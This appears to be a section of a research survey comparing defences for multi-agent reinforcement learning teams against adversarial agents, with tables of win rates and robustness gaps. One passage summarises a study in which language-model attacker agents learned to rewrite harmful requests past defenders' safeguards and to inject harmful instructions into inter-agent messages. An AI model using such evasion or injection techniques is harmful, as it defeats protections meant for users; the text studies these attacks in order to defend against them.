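The main experiments used MAPPO to train all the teams. The comparison includes EIR-MAPPO, RAP, and Generalised Maxmin, whose attacker behaves cooperatively half the time. The table shows average scores against three attackers that none of the methods had trained against. The StarCraft figures are win rates, and the other two columns show rewards rescaled from 0 to 100.

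| | Food collecting | Cooperative navigation | 2s3z | MMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 28 | 58 | 16 | 45 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 24 | 49 | 39 | 72 |
| Generalised Maxmin | 39 | 60 | 30 | 78 |
| RAP | 23 | 13 | 38 | 80 |
| BATPAL | 49 | 73 | 65 | 88 |
| Trained for the exact attacker | 58 | 78 | 83 | 91 |

BATPAL was the best of the defences in every environment, and without an attack it did at least as well as undefended MAPPO. It did not always come first in other tests. On 11m, against the attacker from EIR-MAPPO's own training, BATPAL teams won 29% of their games, compared with 51% for EIR-MAPPO teams. On MMM, a version trained to withstand three hostile agents lost every game when all three acted to cause as much harm as possible.

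How well the other defences work depends heavily on the environment, even though the learning algorithm is the same throughout. RAP raises the score by 35 points on MMM but lowers it by 45 in cooperative navigation, where it scored only 57 even without an attack. Its designers intended it for single agents, so the team version may have needed more tuning there.

BATPAL's settings also work better in some environments than in others. With three severity levels instead of four, its win rate against the unfamiliar attacker that aimed only to do harm fell from 72% to 16% on 2s3z, but only from 89% to 87% on MMM. Testing three levels on MMM alone would not have revealed the failure on 2s3z.

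### What happens when the attack changes

The same experiments show how much a defence loses when it meets an attack it didn't train against. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so a fair measure is how far each defence falls short of a team trained for that exact attacker. These are the average shortfalls on 2s3z, in percentage points:

| Defence | Attacks from its own training | Other attacks |
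|---|---|---|
| Generalised Maxmin | 5 | 57 |
| RAP | 6 | 45 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 45 | 54 |
| BATPAL | 21 | 19 |

Generalised Maxmin and RAP performed nearly as well as the specially trained team against their own attackers, but lost most of that advantage against others. BATPAL performed about equally well in both cases, somewhat worse than the other two against familiar attacks but much better against unfamiliar ones.

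Variety among the training attackers doesn't explain this on its own. Kazari and Dán also trained a team against four ready-made attackers chosen to differ from one another. Against the attacker from Generalised Maxmin's training, this team won 19% of its games on 2s3z, compared with 50% for BATPAL. Removing BATPAL's estimate of who is hostile cut its win rate against the unfamiliar attacker that aimed only to do harm from 72% to about 33%, and so did replacing the estimate with the correct answer. The correct answer probably hurt because a policy trained with it responds to each severity level in one fixed way, although two attackers at the same level can behave quite differently.

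ROMANCE shows a similar weakness. It trains against attackers that can interfere only a few times per battle. When Kazari and Dán let an attacker control one agent throughout a battle on 2s3z, ROMANCE's win rate fell from 97% to 23% under the mildest attack and to between 5% and 8% under six others. They acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison with BATPAL, but it shows that a defended team can lose most of its battles when the attacker has more power than the defence was designed for.

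### Retraining a defence or moving it

Researchers can test a defence in several environments by training a new team in each one, which tests the training method, or by training one team and moving it to the others, which tests what the team has learned. Kazari and Dán trained BATPAL anew in every environment. The teams in the SAJA and SUB-PLAY tests also trained separately for each scenario, and those in the neutral-agent study trained separately for each map. None of these results shows that a trained team would stay protected in a new environment.

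Agents trained with a defence often can't be moved to another environment, because the possible observations and actions differ. ERNIE's traffic tests avoided this problem by moving agents to larger grids. Full ERNIE helped QCOMBO on those grids but not COMA, so whether a defence still works after a move may depend on the learning algorithm.

Language models are easier to move between environments, because they take text as input whatever the task. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained groups of three agents built on Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Each action is a complete written response. The attackers learned to rewrite harmful requests to get past the defenders' safeguards, while the defenders learned to resist these attacks and solve mathematics problems. Before training the two sides against each other, the researchers trained the attackers on about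 4,000 examples of such rewriting.

The tests used three attacks. NetSafe gives one agent a malicious personality, AutoInject inserts harmful instructions into messages between agents, and UserHijack changes the user's original instruction. For the larger model, training reduced the average success rate of NetSafe from 24% to 3%. The table shows results for the other two attacks on three kinds of task, before and after training. All figures are averages over three ways of connecting the agents: in a chain, in a tree, or each to all the others.

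| Attack | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInject | 26% → 2% | 30% → 3% | 18% → 1% |
| UserHijack | 30% → 3% | 24% → 7% | 29% → 9% |

The defenders had trained only on mathematics, so the science and programming results show how well the defence works in new environments. Most of the protection remained, though less of it did against UserHijack, where training prevented 91% of otherwise successful attacks on mathematics tasks, 72% on science and 69% on programming. The mathematics test had only 60 problems, so chance may explain part of the difference.

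Agents can behave unsafely even when the group's final answer is safe. When every agent could message every other, AutoInject succeeded on only 3% of the mathematics problems, yet 45% of the agents behaved unsafely at some point.

Pan and colleagues varied other parts of the training but always used the same learning algorithm, REINFORCE++, which limits each update much as PPO does. Defenders that trained individually, or against a fixed set of attacks, were about 12% less robust to NetSafe. Training also became less stable when the researchers stopped comparing each agent's reward with the average for its side. These results support training the agents together against attackers that keep learning, but they don't show whether another algorithm would do as well.

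### Which change costs the most?

The studies use different attacks and scoring systems, so their losses can't be added up or compared directly. The table instead gives examples in which choosing the better of two defences in one situation would mean using the worse one in another. The scores are win rates, except in cooperative navigation.

| What changes | Better before the change | After the change |
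|---|---|---|
| Attack, on 2s3z | Generalised Maxmin 64, BATPAL 50 | Generalised Maxmin 19, BATPAL 57 |
| Environment, 2s3z to MMM | EIR-MAPPO 39, Generalised Maxmin 30 | EIR-MAPPO 72, Generalised Maxmin 78 |
| Environment, 2s3z to navigation | RAP 38, Generalised Maxmin 30 | RAP 13, Generalised Maxmin 60 |
| Algorithm, QMIX to QPLEX | RANDOM 63, RAP 58 | RANDOM 53, RAP 61 |

In the first row, the attack changes from the one Generalised Maxmin trained against to five that neither method had trained against. The wrong choice loses 38 points. The two environment changes, with the teams retrained each time, lead to losses of 6 and 47 points. The change of algorithm leads to a loss of 8 points, the largest such loss in the six-map averages for QMIX, VDN and QPLEX.

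The contrast between changing the attack and changing the algorithm is weaker than these figures suggest, because the attack result comes from one map. On 3m alone, choosing RANDOM over ERNIE because it did better with VDN would have lost 32 points with QPLEX, nearly as much as the change of attack. On MMM, changing the attack would not have led to the same mistake, because BATPAL was already slightly ahead against Generalised Maxmin's own attacker. The three algorithms also belong to one family, and switching from QMIX to MAPPO could cause a larger loss.
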